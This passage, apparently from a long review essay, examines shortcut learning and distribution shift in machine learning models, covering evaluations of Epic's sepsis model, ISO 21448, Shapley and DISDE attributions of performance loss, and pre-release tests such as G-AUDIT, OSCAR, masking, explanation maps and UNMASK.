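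Clinicians' decisions still affect the result in another way, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only after somebody had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Cases that doctors never treated are therefore missing. The alerts were also live, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics can help create the label that makes it correct. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the change of model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

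Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem of live alerts by running a locally trained version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. This did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. They report no significant loss overall, but the lactate result suggests that the new model still does better once clinicians have begun to investigate.

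Local training may not be the main reason for the improvement. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version at Tufts Medicine, without local training. That figure uses one score per hospital stay. When the researchers tested at each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Again, a stricter test lowered the score without a shift. The drop means that recognising which patients will develop sepsis is easier than recognising when they will, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut.

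Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version of Epic's sepsis model. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) examined whether Epic's model changed patient care and outcomes. It compared 86,884 encounters in one health system before clinicians could see the model's output with 14,254 afterwards. Mortality in the later group was 1.21%, compared with the 1.82% that a statistical model predicted for the same patients without the alerts. Antibiotic use was 43.5%, also below the expected 47.0%.

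The alerts alone probably don't explain the mortality result. It amounts to a one-third fall in all hospital deaths. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those. The expected rate came from models fitted to the earlier period, so any other improvement in care, or a change in the patients, would look like a benefit of the alerts. The later period also ran only from late August to late December.

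A randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland gives stronger evidence of a more modest benefit, and its results appeared before Epic released the second version. Among 598 emergency patients with sepsis, those whose clinicians saw the model's warning received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, according to figures in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. They also spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks (a median of 24.1 against 22.5). The warning came with an automatic message to a pharmacist, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that the model did not speed up antibiotics. If the benefit at MetroHealth is real, the model still may not have detected sepsis before the doctors did. At Michigan the first order was most often for a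 lactate test, and a warning that arrives after that order but before the one for antibiotics can still speed up treatment.

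## Can the blame be divided?

None of the three possible causes could on its own have produced the failure at the second hospital, so an obvious answer is that the fault and the trigger caused it together. Car makers already have a standard built on this idea. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards in driver assistance and automated driving systems that arise even though nothing has broken. The published version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), traces these hazards to "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits on how well the system performs.

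ISO's 2021 draft of the standard defines an insufficient specification as one that leads to hazardous behaviour "in combination with one or more triggering conditions". One of its examples is a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because the specification left them out, so the car is dangerous only when it encounters one of those signs. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the industry standards body ASAM, describes a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that makes the system react, possibly leading to a hazardous event. An insufficiency and its triggering condition correspond closely to a dormant fault and its activation pattern in dependable computing.

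The draft explicitly includes machine learning. It acknowledges that one could call the insufficiencies systematic faults, but distinguishes them from the faults in ISO 26262, an older standard that assumes the intended function is safe and covers departures from that function. The distinction suits the marker-based model, which does exactly what it learned in training.

Under ISO 21448, developers have to look for both insufficiencies and triggers before release and keep watching for them afterwards. They can respond by changing the system, restricting its use or handing control back to the driver. Foreseeable misuse counts as a possible trigger, so a car maker can't simply blame an inattentive driver. But calling the causes joint doesn't show how much each contributed, which a hospital with money for only one repair may want to know.

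### Putting numbers on a joint cause

The error rates in the invented example form a small table.

| Error rate | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-based model | 15% | 15% |
| Marker-based model | 5% | 50% |

Compared with the sign-based model at the first hospital, the shortcut alone lowers the error rate by 10 points, and the shift alone doesn't change it. Together they raise it by 35 points. The separate effects add up to −10, so combining them adds 45 points.

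A common way to divide such a total is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. It is each contributor's average effect on the result when the contributors are added one at a time, in every possible order. If the shortcut is added first, it contributes −10 points and the shift then contributes 45. If the shift is added first, it contributes 0 and the shortcut then contributes 35. The averages are 12.5 points for the shortcut and 22.5 for the shift, which add up to 35.

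The figure of 64% for the shift's share of the blame comes from an average that doesn't correspond to anything that happened. The shortcut came first, and in that order the shift gets all 45 points of blame while the shortcut gets credit for saving 10. A doctor who has only worked at the second hospital would compare the two models there and blame the shortcut for all 35 points. Shapley's rule splits the 45-point interaction equally because it treats the contributors symmetrically. That may be a fair way for business partners to share a profit, but no measurement at either hospital could show that it is the correct way to share blame.

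The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose the model follows the marker only when the lopsided data and the ordinary learning procedure are both present, so that changing either one would produce the sign-based model. If the data, the procedure and the shift count as three contributors, their Shapley shares are 10, 10 and 15 points. The shift's share falls from 22.5 to 15 points, and the combined share of the other two rises from 12.5 to 20, although no error rate has changed. The Shapley split is a bookkeeping convention, and anyone who reports it should include the table it came from.

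### Which of the changes did the damage?

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values more narrowly, to divide a model's drop in performance in a new setting among the things that changed there. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly cause which others, and use it to break the data into separate mechanisms. Each mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. For the X-rays, the mechanisms would be how common pneumonia is, how often it shows in the lung, and how often the marker accompanies it.

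They then estimate how the model would perform if only some of the mechanisms had changed. No such data exist, so they reweight the development examples to imitate each mixture of old and new mechanisms. The Shapley formula turns these estimates into a share for each mechanism. In the invented example, only the marker's mechanism changed, so it would receive all 45 points of the marker-based model's rise from 5% to 50%.

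The method needs the causal graph, and the paper shows why with an example. A model predicts y by multiplying x by a number φ, and its error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. In one version of the world y causes x, so x = y + noise, and the mean of y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In another version x causes y, so y = x + noise, and the mean of x makes the same move. The expected error rises by the same amount in both:

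(1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²)

If φ is 0.5 and the mean moves from 0 to 2, the rise is 1 in both worlds. The correct attribution is to y in one world and to x in the other, so the size of the change can't show which attribution is correct. Data from both settings might help if only one mechanism had changed, because an investigator could look for the conditional distribution that stayed the same. But observational data generally don't reveal which variable causes which, so Zhang and colleagues assume that experts supply the causal graph and that it has no unobserved variables. In the X-ray case, this is close to assuming that the investigator already knows about the marker.

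One of their experiments also shows that the method cannot attribute differences in performance to training. They trained two networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high numbers, with a colour that matched the label in 85% of the training images. One network had standard training, and the other used GroupDRO, a procedure that minimises error in the group where the model does worst. When the link between colour and label changed, the method attributed the standard network's whole drop in performance to that change, but it attributed almost nothing to it for the GroupDRO network. Both results are correct, but the two networks faced the same shift, so the difference between them came from training. The method holds the model fixed and counts only changes in the data as possible causes, so it explains only the move along the bottom row of the two-by-two table.

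Even when error is attributed to a shift, the remedy can be better training data rather than monitoring. In a simulated case, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on intensive-care patients from the Midwest, deliberately including too few older patients, and tested it on patients from the South. The change in age accounted for 29.5% of the increase in error. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data and retraining reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%.

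### Changed inputs or a changed link?

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop in performance into a covariate part and a concept part without a causal graph. If an input occurs in only one of the two settings, there is no way to tell how the label's dependence on it has changed. The paper's method, DISDE, therefore compares the settings on a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input x in development and deployment, its density under S is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

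Let R_P(x) be the model's expected error on input x in development, and R_Q(x) its expected error on the same input in deployment. The increase in error is the sum of three steps:

1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], which moves from the development inputs to the shared ones and keeps the old link between input and label.
2. E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], which keeps the shared inputs and changes the link.
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], which keeps the new link and moves to the deployment inputs.

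The middle step is the concept part, and the other two make up the covariate part. To estimate them, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which setting an example came from. They give the most weight to examples whose setting is hard to predict.

For the marker-based model in the invented example, the three steps are 2.6, 28.6 and 13.8 points. The second step is the concept part, and the first and third add up to a covariate part of 16.4 points, even though the hospitals differ in only one respect. Zhang's method would assign all 45 points to the marker's link with the disease.

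If the lung sign always matches the diagnosis and the model follows the marker anyway, as a badly trained one might, the whole failure counts as covariate shift. The split also changes if the analyst looks only at the marker. Half the images at each hospital have a marker pointing to pneumonia, so the inputs seem unchanged. In every row of the table below, the model follows the marker and its error rate rises from 5% to 50%.

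| What the analyst treats as the input | Covariate part | Concept part |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and a lung sign that is right 85% of the time | 16.4 points | 28.6 points |
| Marker and a lung sign that is always right | 45 points | 0 points |
| Marker alone | 0 points | 45 points |

The terms describe how much information the chosen inputs contain about the label, so "covariate shift" does not imply that the model learned badly, nor "concept shift" that the world changed. Zhang and colleagues found mostly covariate shift when they moved tumour classifiers between five hospitals. This fits the second row fairly well, because pathologists had made the labels from the same images.

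Cai and colleagues used census records to train a model to predict which people in West Virginia had jobs, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Using DISDE, they attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in how the inputs relate to employment and 2.1 to a change in the inputs themselves. When they added education and retrained the model, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Much of the apparent change in how the inputs relate to employment was therefore a change in education, which the first model lacked.

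The covariate terms can also help in choosing a repair. Cai and colleagues trained one employment model only on people aged 25 or under and another on data that overrepresented them. For the first model, the third step accounted for nearly the whole drop, a sign that the new data included kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. Training on people of all ages raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. The second model's data already included older people, and giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

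Training can move a failure from one category to the other. In a test on satellite images, Cai and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained by DANN, a method designed to make old and new images look alike in the network's internal features. They applied DISDE to those features. The standard network lost 7.4 points of accuracy on the newer images, essentially none of it through a changed link. The DANN network lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 came through a changed link. The images and labels were the same for both networks, so the failure changed category because of the training. The DANN network did no better on the newer images.

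Even here, DISDE analyses each network separately and treats it as fixed, so it can show that two models fail in different ways but not how much error a different model would have avoided. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) compares an old model with a replacement trained on shifted data, and has separate terms for the change of model and the change of data. But it measures both models on the original population and assumes that the label's dependence on the input stays the same. Its terms add up to an upper limit on the change in error, not the change itself. *TRACE* could help the first hospital decide whether an update is safe for its own patients, but it would not explain why the old model failed at the second hospital.

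### Where the losses are concentrated

Averaging over all cases can hide the most useful evidence of a shortcut. In the invented example, the marker-based model's error rate rises from about 1% at the first hospital to 15% at the second when the marker and the lung sign agree, and from 23% to 85% when they disagree. An investigator who looked at the cases where the two disagree would have a good chance of spotting the marker.

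*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) searches for such groups automatically. The user chooses the smallest group size and performance loss that matter. The method then tests whether any group at least that large has lost at least that much, through changed inputs or a changed link between inputs and outcome. If so, it tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the loss. The method builds on *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the full causal graph with hypotheses about which variables had shifted and scored how well each explained the pattern of losses.

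Singh and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. It fell by 15.4% in one group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The number of emergency department visits best explained both kinds of shift. When the researchers investigated this, they found that the two hospitals' data had been prepared differently. Once they corrected the difference, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any group. The cause was data preparation rather than a shortcut or a difference in the patients, so retraining the model or restricting its use would not have been the obvious fix.

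In another case, they moved a model that predicts who has public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUROC in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected group, using the demographic variables the method had picked out, raised the AUROC to 0.748. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the narrower one is better, but it did no worse with a smaller change.

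Unusually, the method's second stage flags a variable when the data fail to rule it out as an explanation. A small dataset rules out very little, so a flag is only a lead to investigate. The method also can't flag a marker that nobody has recorded as a variable. It can search for affected groups in images or text, but it can't explain the loss unless somebody lists the relevant concepts in advance. Like DISDE, it examines an existing model, so it can't show whether the data or the learning procedure made that model vulnerable.

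### Changing only the suspected cue

Another approach is to test the model directly instead of dividing the drop. If altering only the suspected cue makes the model worse, the model must have been using it. DeGrave's team did this by swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a formal criterion for deepfake audio detectors.

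Researchers studying fake-speech detection distinguish three kinds of trace in a recording. The first comes from speech synthesis itself, and a good detector should use it. The second comes from incidental choices by whoever made the fakes, such as how much silence to leave before the first word. The third comes from telephone lines and audio compression, which affect real and fake speech alike. A model has a "confounded shortcut dependency" if an incidental trace predicts the label in the training data and the model's internal representation still depends on that trace when the synthesis traces are held constant. They define ordinary domain shift as a change in the third kind of trace.

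Silence was the main suspected shortcut. In the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a standard collection of real and fake speech, the length of the silences differed strongly between real and fake recordings. The researchers added four seconds of silence to the test recordings and measured each detector's cost, a weighted total of its two kinds of error. The approximate costs below are calculated from the relative changes they report. The first and third detectors were trained with a standard method that adds noise to the recordings. The other two were trained with a broader method that includes trimming silences.

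| Detector | Unaltered | Silence before fakes only | Silence before all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 2019 data | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| With trimming, 2019 data | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Standard training, more data | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With trimming, more data | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Rubio and colleagues emphasise that the first detector's cost rose more than sixtyfold, while the detectors trained with trimming changed far less and were "fully decoupled" from the shortcut. The sixtyfold rise is real, but it is so large largely because the starting cost was tiny. With silence before the fakes, the first detector still did slightly better than the second. "Fully decoupled" is too strong, because the fourth detector's cost doubled when every recording began with silence. More data also helped more than the researchers' discussion suggests. It cut the standard detector's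 cost after padding from 0.26 to 0.10, though it did not remove the detector's reliance on silence.

The best evidence comes from the 2021 edition, whose organisers had removed the silence at the start of the real recordings. Adding silence to all of that edition's recordings lowered the first detector's cost by about a fifth. Extra silence would probably not help a detector that ignored it. The researchers think the added silence partly restored the pattern the detector had learned to expect from real speech.

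Comparing silence with compression supports their distinction between a shortcut and ordinary domain shift. One telephone codec raised the costs of the first two detectors by similar proportions, 81% and 68%, whereas silence affected them very differently. This is a useful clue but not proof, because two models that share a shortcut could also fail together.

The test has some weaknesses. The detectors process only about four seconds of audio, and Rubio and colleagues do not say whether they added the silence before or after cutting the recordings to that length. If they added it before, silence at the start would have pushed out nearly all the speech. This is unlikely, because the second detector's cost fell slightly when every recording began with silence, which could hardly have happened if nearly all the speech were missing. Four seconds is also much longer than the silences in the training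 data, so some errors may reflect unfamiliar input rather than a learned rule about silence. The researchers also kept each detector's decision threshold fixed, so a general rise or fall in its scores would count as extra errors even if it still ranked real and fake recordings correctly.

A drop in performance also isn't enough to identify a shortcut. When the researchers removed the lowest sound frequencies from all the recordings, every detector got much worse. They attribute this to the loss of real synthesis traces, which a detector is supposed to use. The test shows that a model relies on something, but somebody still has to decide whether the model should rely on it. Steinmann's definition of a shortcut requires the same judgment about the intended task.

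The criterion also does not divide the blame between the data and the learning procedure, because it requires both a correlation in the training data and a representation that picks it up. The size of the effect does not indicate the size of a real failure either. Reversing the marker on every image at the first hospital would raise the marker-based model's error rate from 5% to 95% and leave the sign-based model's at 15%. That would be conclusive evidence of reliance on the marker, but the 90-point rise is twice the rise at the second hospital, where the marker is uninformative rather than reversed.

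## Could the shortcut have been found before release?

Methods for dividing the blame start from a model that has failed or a cue that somebody suspects. Before release, developers have no failure and often no suspected cue to start from. Calling a shortcut a training fault is useful in practice only if developers can find it at this stage, because otherwise they can do nothing until the model fails in use. Researchers now offer several kinds of test for finding shortcuts before release, which differ mainly in what a developer must already know.

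### Auditing the data

The earliest test comes before anyone trains a diagnostic model and needs only the images, their labels and whatever else the hospitals recorded. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed such an audit, G-AUDIT, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). It scores every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, for utility and detectability, the same two properties that mattered in the photoacoustic study.

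As Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues explain in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), utility is the reduction in uncertainty about the label Y that comes from knowing the attribute A:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The researchers adjust the result for chance. In the invented hospital, half the images show pneumonia, so the diagnosis has 1 bit of uncertainty. Before any adjustment, knowing the marker removes 0.71 bits and knowing the lung sign removes 0.39.

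The researchers measure detectability by training a network to predict the attribute from the image, then calculating how much its predictions on images it was not trained on reveal about the true values. If most images from one machine show pneumonia, however, the network could predict the machine by recognising pneumonia. When the disease affects how the image looks, they therefore train separate networks on patients with and without it.

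They audited a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions with labels for malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Either score alone would be misleading. Networks can detect skin colour to some extent, but it is unrelated to malignancy in this collection, so a model gains nothing by using it. Age is informative but hard to read from a lesion image. The year and the image size score high on both measures. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the test, so the networks must have recognised something correlated with the original size, probably the camera or the clinic. ICT&health describes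 a skin-cancer collection from two clinics, one that mainly treated high-risk patients and a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly put rulers in its photographs. The audit did not include rulers as an attribute, so it could have pointed to them only indirectly, through something like image size.

For a yes-or-no cue and equally common labels, a utility of 0.05 means that the cue and label agree in about 63% of cases. The photoacoustic networks were already biased at roughly that strength, though the comparison is loose because years and image sizes have many possible values. Drenkow and colleagues also estimated the effect of such a cue by adding an artificial mark to the images, setting its utility and reversing its link to the label in the test. For a mark as useful as the image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This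 is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and the reversal complete.

The audit works the same way on text and tables. The researchers applied it to 5,201 excerpts from medical notes, where models judged whether the wording stigmatised the patient. Clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. The results could still be unfair, because the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as temperature, and others were treatments, such as ventilator use. Detectability means less in a table because the model often receives the attribute as a column.

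An attribute can score high without being a shortcut. Ventilator use indicates how ill a patient is, but it also reflects a doctor's decision, which was the problem with the antibiotic orders in Epic's model. The lung sign in the invented hospital would also score high on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge which attributes are shortcuts. They overstate what their procedure can do when they write that it would automatically have exposed the X-ray markers and chest tubes that earlier researchers found by eye. It could have done so only if the dataset had a column for markers or tubes.

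### What a model encodes and what it uses

An audit can show that a shortcut is available, but not that a model uses it. A common next step is to check whether the attribute behind the shortcut can be read from the model's internal features. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) show why this is poor evidence in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They trained networks to recognise blond hair, some on photographs in which hair colour almost always matched gender and others on more balanced photographs. A simple classifier could read gender from the first kind of network with an AUROC of 0.98 and from the balanced kind with 0.97. Yet the balanced networks did much better on their worst group. Both kinds had learned to represent gender, but only the first relied on it heavily.

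Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms but makes weak shortcuts easier to miss. Cajas and colleagues ran twelve detectors on artificial features with planted shortcuts of known strength. Requiring at least seven to agree removed every false alarm on data without a shortcut. But only five detected the weakest shortcut, so the rule would have missed it.

Achara's team built a method called OSCAR to test reliance more directly. It uses attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a model's answer, to compare the model under test with two other networks. One is trained for the same task on data in which the attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the labels, and the other predicts the attribute itself. The researchers divide the images into regions, rank the regions by their importance to each network in every image, and take each region's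 median rank. They then correlate the rankings of the tested model and the attribute predictor, after removing what each has in common with the balanced network. A high correlation means that the tested model and the attribute predictor rely on similar regions, beyond what the task explains.

The researchers tested OSCAR on photographs (hair colour and gender), chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs and sex) and brain scans (Alzheimer's disease and sex). In the photographs and X-rays, they made the link between the two so strong that only 50 of 10,000 training images went against it. The correlations across the three tasks ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the share of exceptions rose to 40%, the correlation moved towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for hair colour. The method can therefore reveal reliance on a cue that people cannot see, such as the diffuse traces of sex in an X-ray.

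However, OSCAR needs a record of the attribute and enough balanced data to train a second model. A developer with such data could test the original model on every combination of attribute and label, which already exposed the problem in these experiments. OSCAR also shows where the cue is. A later paper, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), points out that averaging across a dataset can hide a cue that appears in only some of the images. Its method groups similar maps to find such cues, but still begins with a known attribute.

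### Hiding the relevant region

Testers can use masking without a record of the cue, as long as they have an idea of where the disease should be visible. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find five conditions using a collection of 93,203 chest X-rays. For some networks, they blacked out the lungs in the images, either along their outline or with a rectangle that also hid the lungs' shape and neighbouring structures.

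Even with the rectangle present during both training and testing, the networks had an AUROC of at least 0.74 on every condition. The lowest was for pneumonia, on which a logistic regression using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60. Networks trained on whole images did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they showed only the lungs. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart, which the lung-shaped mask leaves visible.

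The X-rays clearly contain usable cues outside the lungs, but it is less certain how much an ordinary model depends on them. A network trained on images without lungs has to use whatever remains, and one trained on whole images may react badly to any large black shape. Some of the remaining information is also medically relevant, since fluid can collect at the edge of the lungs. The networks recovered much of their performance when the researchers showed them a rectangle around the lungs instead of the exact outline.

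On 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, the same test gave the result one would expect from a model without a shortcut. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. With the disc hidden, networks scored 0.58 or 0.44 depending on the mask, compared with 0.68 on whole images and 0.78 on the disc alone.

But a model can rely on the right part of an image and still use the wrong feature. Doctors check for glaucoma by looking at how much of the disc its central hollow takes up, because the disc's size alone does not indicate the disease. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the disc-only network's AUROC rose to 1.0. The network apparently used the larger cut-out as a sign of disease. This shows that passing the masking test does not rule out a shortcut. It doesn't prove that a network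 trained on whole photographs uses disc size, since here the edge of each cut-out made the size of the disc easy to detect.

### Cues that nobody suspected

Developers who don't suspect a particular shortcut often turn to explanation maps, which include the kind of pictures OSCAR compares. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these maps help detect unknown shortcuts. In one experiment, networks estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one age group. They kept only networks that clearly relied on the cue, meaning that adding it to images from other groups changed the network's answer more than 85% of the time.

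Maps of tagged images usually highlighted the tag. The blur was much harder to find, even for someone looking for it. Maps of untagged images did not clearly show that the model would rely on a tag when one was present. The maps also produced false positives, often highlighting the tag when the model did not use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible misleading cues. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), people who saw no explanation gave a faulty model a median rating of 4. Among people who had not been warned, each of the three explanation methods lowered the median to 3, so the explanations created some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been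 warned and used a method that tests a named concept. One of the methods also lowered the median for a sound model to 3, so some of the doubt was not specific to faulty models.

Later work is more favourable to the maps in some settings. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some methods may detect unknown cues. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a small white square in the corner of every training picture of a car. With the square present, two mapping methods peaked on it in 96% and 100% of pictures. Without it, one still peaked on the empty corner in 92% of pictures, the other in only 56%. A map that highlights an empty corner would make most people suspicious, but a cue that moves from picture to picture leaves no such trace, and looking at one map at a time may not reveal it. *Aggregating Local Saliency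 Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises many maps together and reports finding cues that appear in only a small fraction of the images.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to identify possible shortcuts. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained sound classifiers on clips in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. They kept the moments that most affected each answer, had six audio models describe them, and used a language model to collect the descriptions that recurred. They did not tell the system which cue to look for. Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was missing, so they had learned the shortcut. The system identified three of these shortcuts: laughter behind applause, a man's voice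 behind cars, and speech behind running water. It described the fourth, wind behind birdsong, only as "continuous sound".

The system also listed a beep and an explosion for an applause classifier trained on clips without laughter. The explosion was a misidentified burst of clapping, and the beep was probably music that the system had cut off abruptly. The researchers consider such unexpected results a strength because they could reveal further shortcuts, but an auditor would still have to listen to the clips to tell a real cue from an artefact of the method.

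For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also tests whether the model relies on each proposed cue. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label in two separate portions of the data. A second language model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and a third checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by a statistically significant average of more than three percentage points, the cue counts as one that the classifier uses. The silence experiments on fake speech followed the same logic, but people had chosen the cue.

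Ravuru and Srivastava tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected ten patterns, including negation and shared words. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, on six. One pattern made the odds of a contradiction ten times as high in the data, so auditing the data alone would have identified it as one of the greatest risks, but neither model used it. On two collections of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns they could test was a shortcut. Words of praise or blame predict the label there, but replacing a word without changing the sentiment barely affected the answer.

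The rewriting sometimes changes the correct label, as it did in six of 100 accepted edits that people checked. In the worst case, this could shift the average by six points, twice the cutoff, so results close to the cutoff are doubtful. The method also finds only cues that somebody can express as a rule about the text, which excludes topic and writing style. It rediscovered the negation and shared-word cues that earlier researchers had documented for these sentence pairs, and on a collection of online comments it recovered six of eight demographic identities without seeing the human annotations. When it found nothing in one set of instructions for AI systems, the researchers could not tell whether the set had no cues or had cues too complex for a rule.

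### Testing at another hospital

External validation can reveal a shortcut that developers didn't suspect, because a model that relies on one should score lower at a new site. It fails when the new site shares the habit that created the shortcut. If two hospitals both send suspected pneumonia cases to one marked machine, a model that relies on the marker will score well at both. Suppose 80% of hospitals have this habit. Testing at one randomly chosen hospital would then miss the shortcut 80% of the time, testing at three would miss it 51% of the time, and testing at ten would miss it 11% of the time. Developers seldom choose hospitals at random, and partners that work together may share routines, so the actual chance of missing the shortcut could be higher.

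Testing at a hospital where the marker only partly matches the diagnosis can be just as misleading. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the marker-based model is right 90% of the time and still beats the sign-based model, which is right 85% of the time. A developer who used that hospital to choose between them would wrongly pick the marker-based model.

Tests on real datasets can also miss shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared question-answering models' results on external tests with their reliance on known shortcuts. The tests differed greatly in how well they reflected this reliance, and some reflected it less well than a simple test on data from the original source. This was partly because the external datasets contained the same shortcuts.

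A low score also does not show what caused it. When Sourget and colleagues tested their chest X-ray networks on an outside collection, the network trained on whole images scored 0.72 for fluid around the lungs, down from at least 0.85. The network trained only on the lungs scored 0.53, even though it could not have learned cues from the rest of the image. It may have done badly because the outside test used whole images, which it had not been trained on.

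External validation is more informative if developers choose hospitals because their routines differ. For the marker, they would need to know how staff assign patients to machines, which they could find out by asking if they thought of the question.

### Foresight and hindsight

By these standards, developers could have found several of the earlier faults before release. A list of sources and labels was enough to reveal the problem in DeGrave's first COVID-19 collection. The hip-fracture data also included a record of the scanner used. Epic's developers knew that their model received antibiotic orders, and could have tested it on predictions made before treatment. Checking for chest tubes takes more effort because standard labels leave them out, but a radiologist could have identified them as a possible cue and marked them on a sample of test images.

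Other failures would not have shown up in any test on older data. Tests could have shown that the sepsis model relied on fever and that Google's model relied on searches for flu treatments, but a doctor would have approved of both cues. Before release, a developer can find out which cues a model relies on, but not that a medically sound cue will become less informative in a pandemic or after a change to a search engine.

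Shortcuts that exist in the data but that nobody recorded are the hardest to classify. G-AUDIT cannot score an unrecorded attribute, and OSCAR has no labels to train its attribute predictor on. UNMASK can find such a shortcut only if it leaves a pattern in the text. Masking and explanation maps can still show that a model uses the wrong part of an image, but they don't help much with scanner noise that covers the whole image. An external test may show that the model performs worse without identifying the cause.

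Another record can sometimes substitute for the missing one, as image size did for the clinic. At Mount Sinai, researchers had no record of the inverted colours in one department's X-rays, but they knew which department had taken each image. However, the two departments' pneumonia rates were so close that if each had supplied half the images, the department's utility would have been only about 0.005 bits. G-AUDIT would have ranked the department as a minor risk, and the developers would have had little reason to look for the inverted colours.

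## Does better training data remove shortcuts?

People who blame shortcuts on the training data would remove them by changing the data until the cue no longer predicts the label. In the invented hospital, the marker agrees with the diagnosis on 9,500 of every 10,000 images. A developer could keep the 500 images where the two disagree and 500 where they agree, and discard the rest. In these 1,000 images the marker carries no information about the diagnosis, so the most accurate classifier relies on the lung sign and is right 85% of the time at both hospitals.

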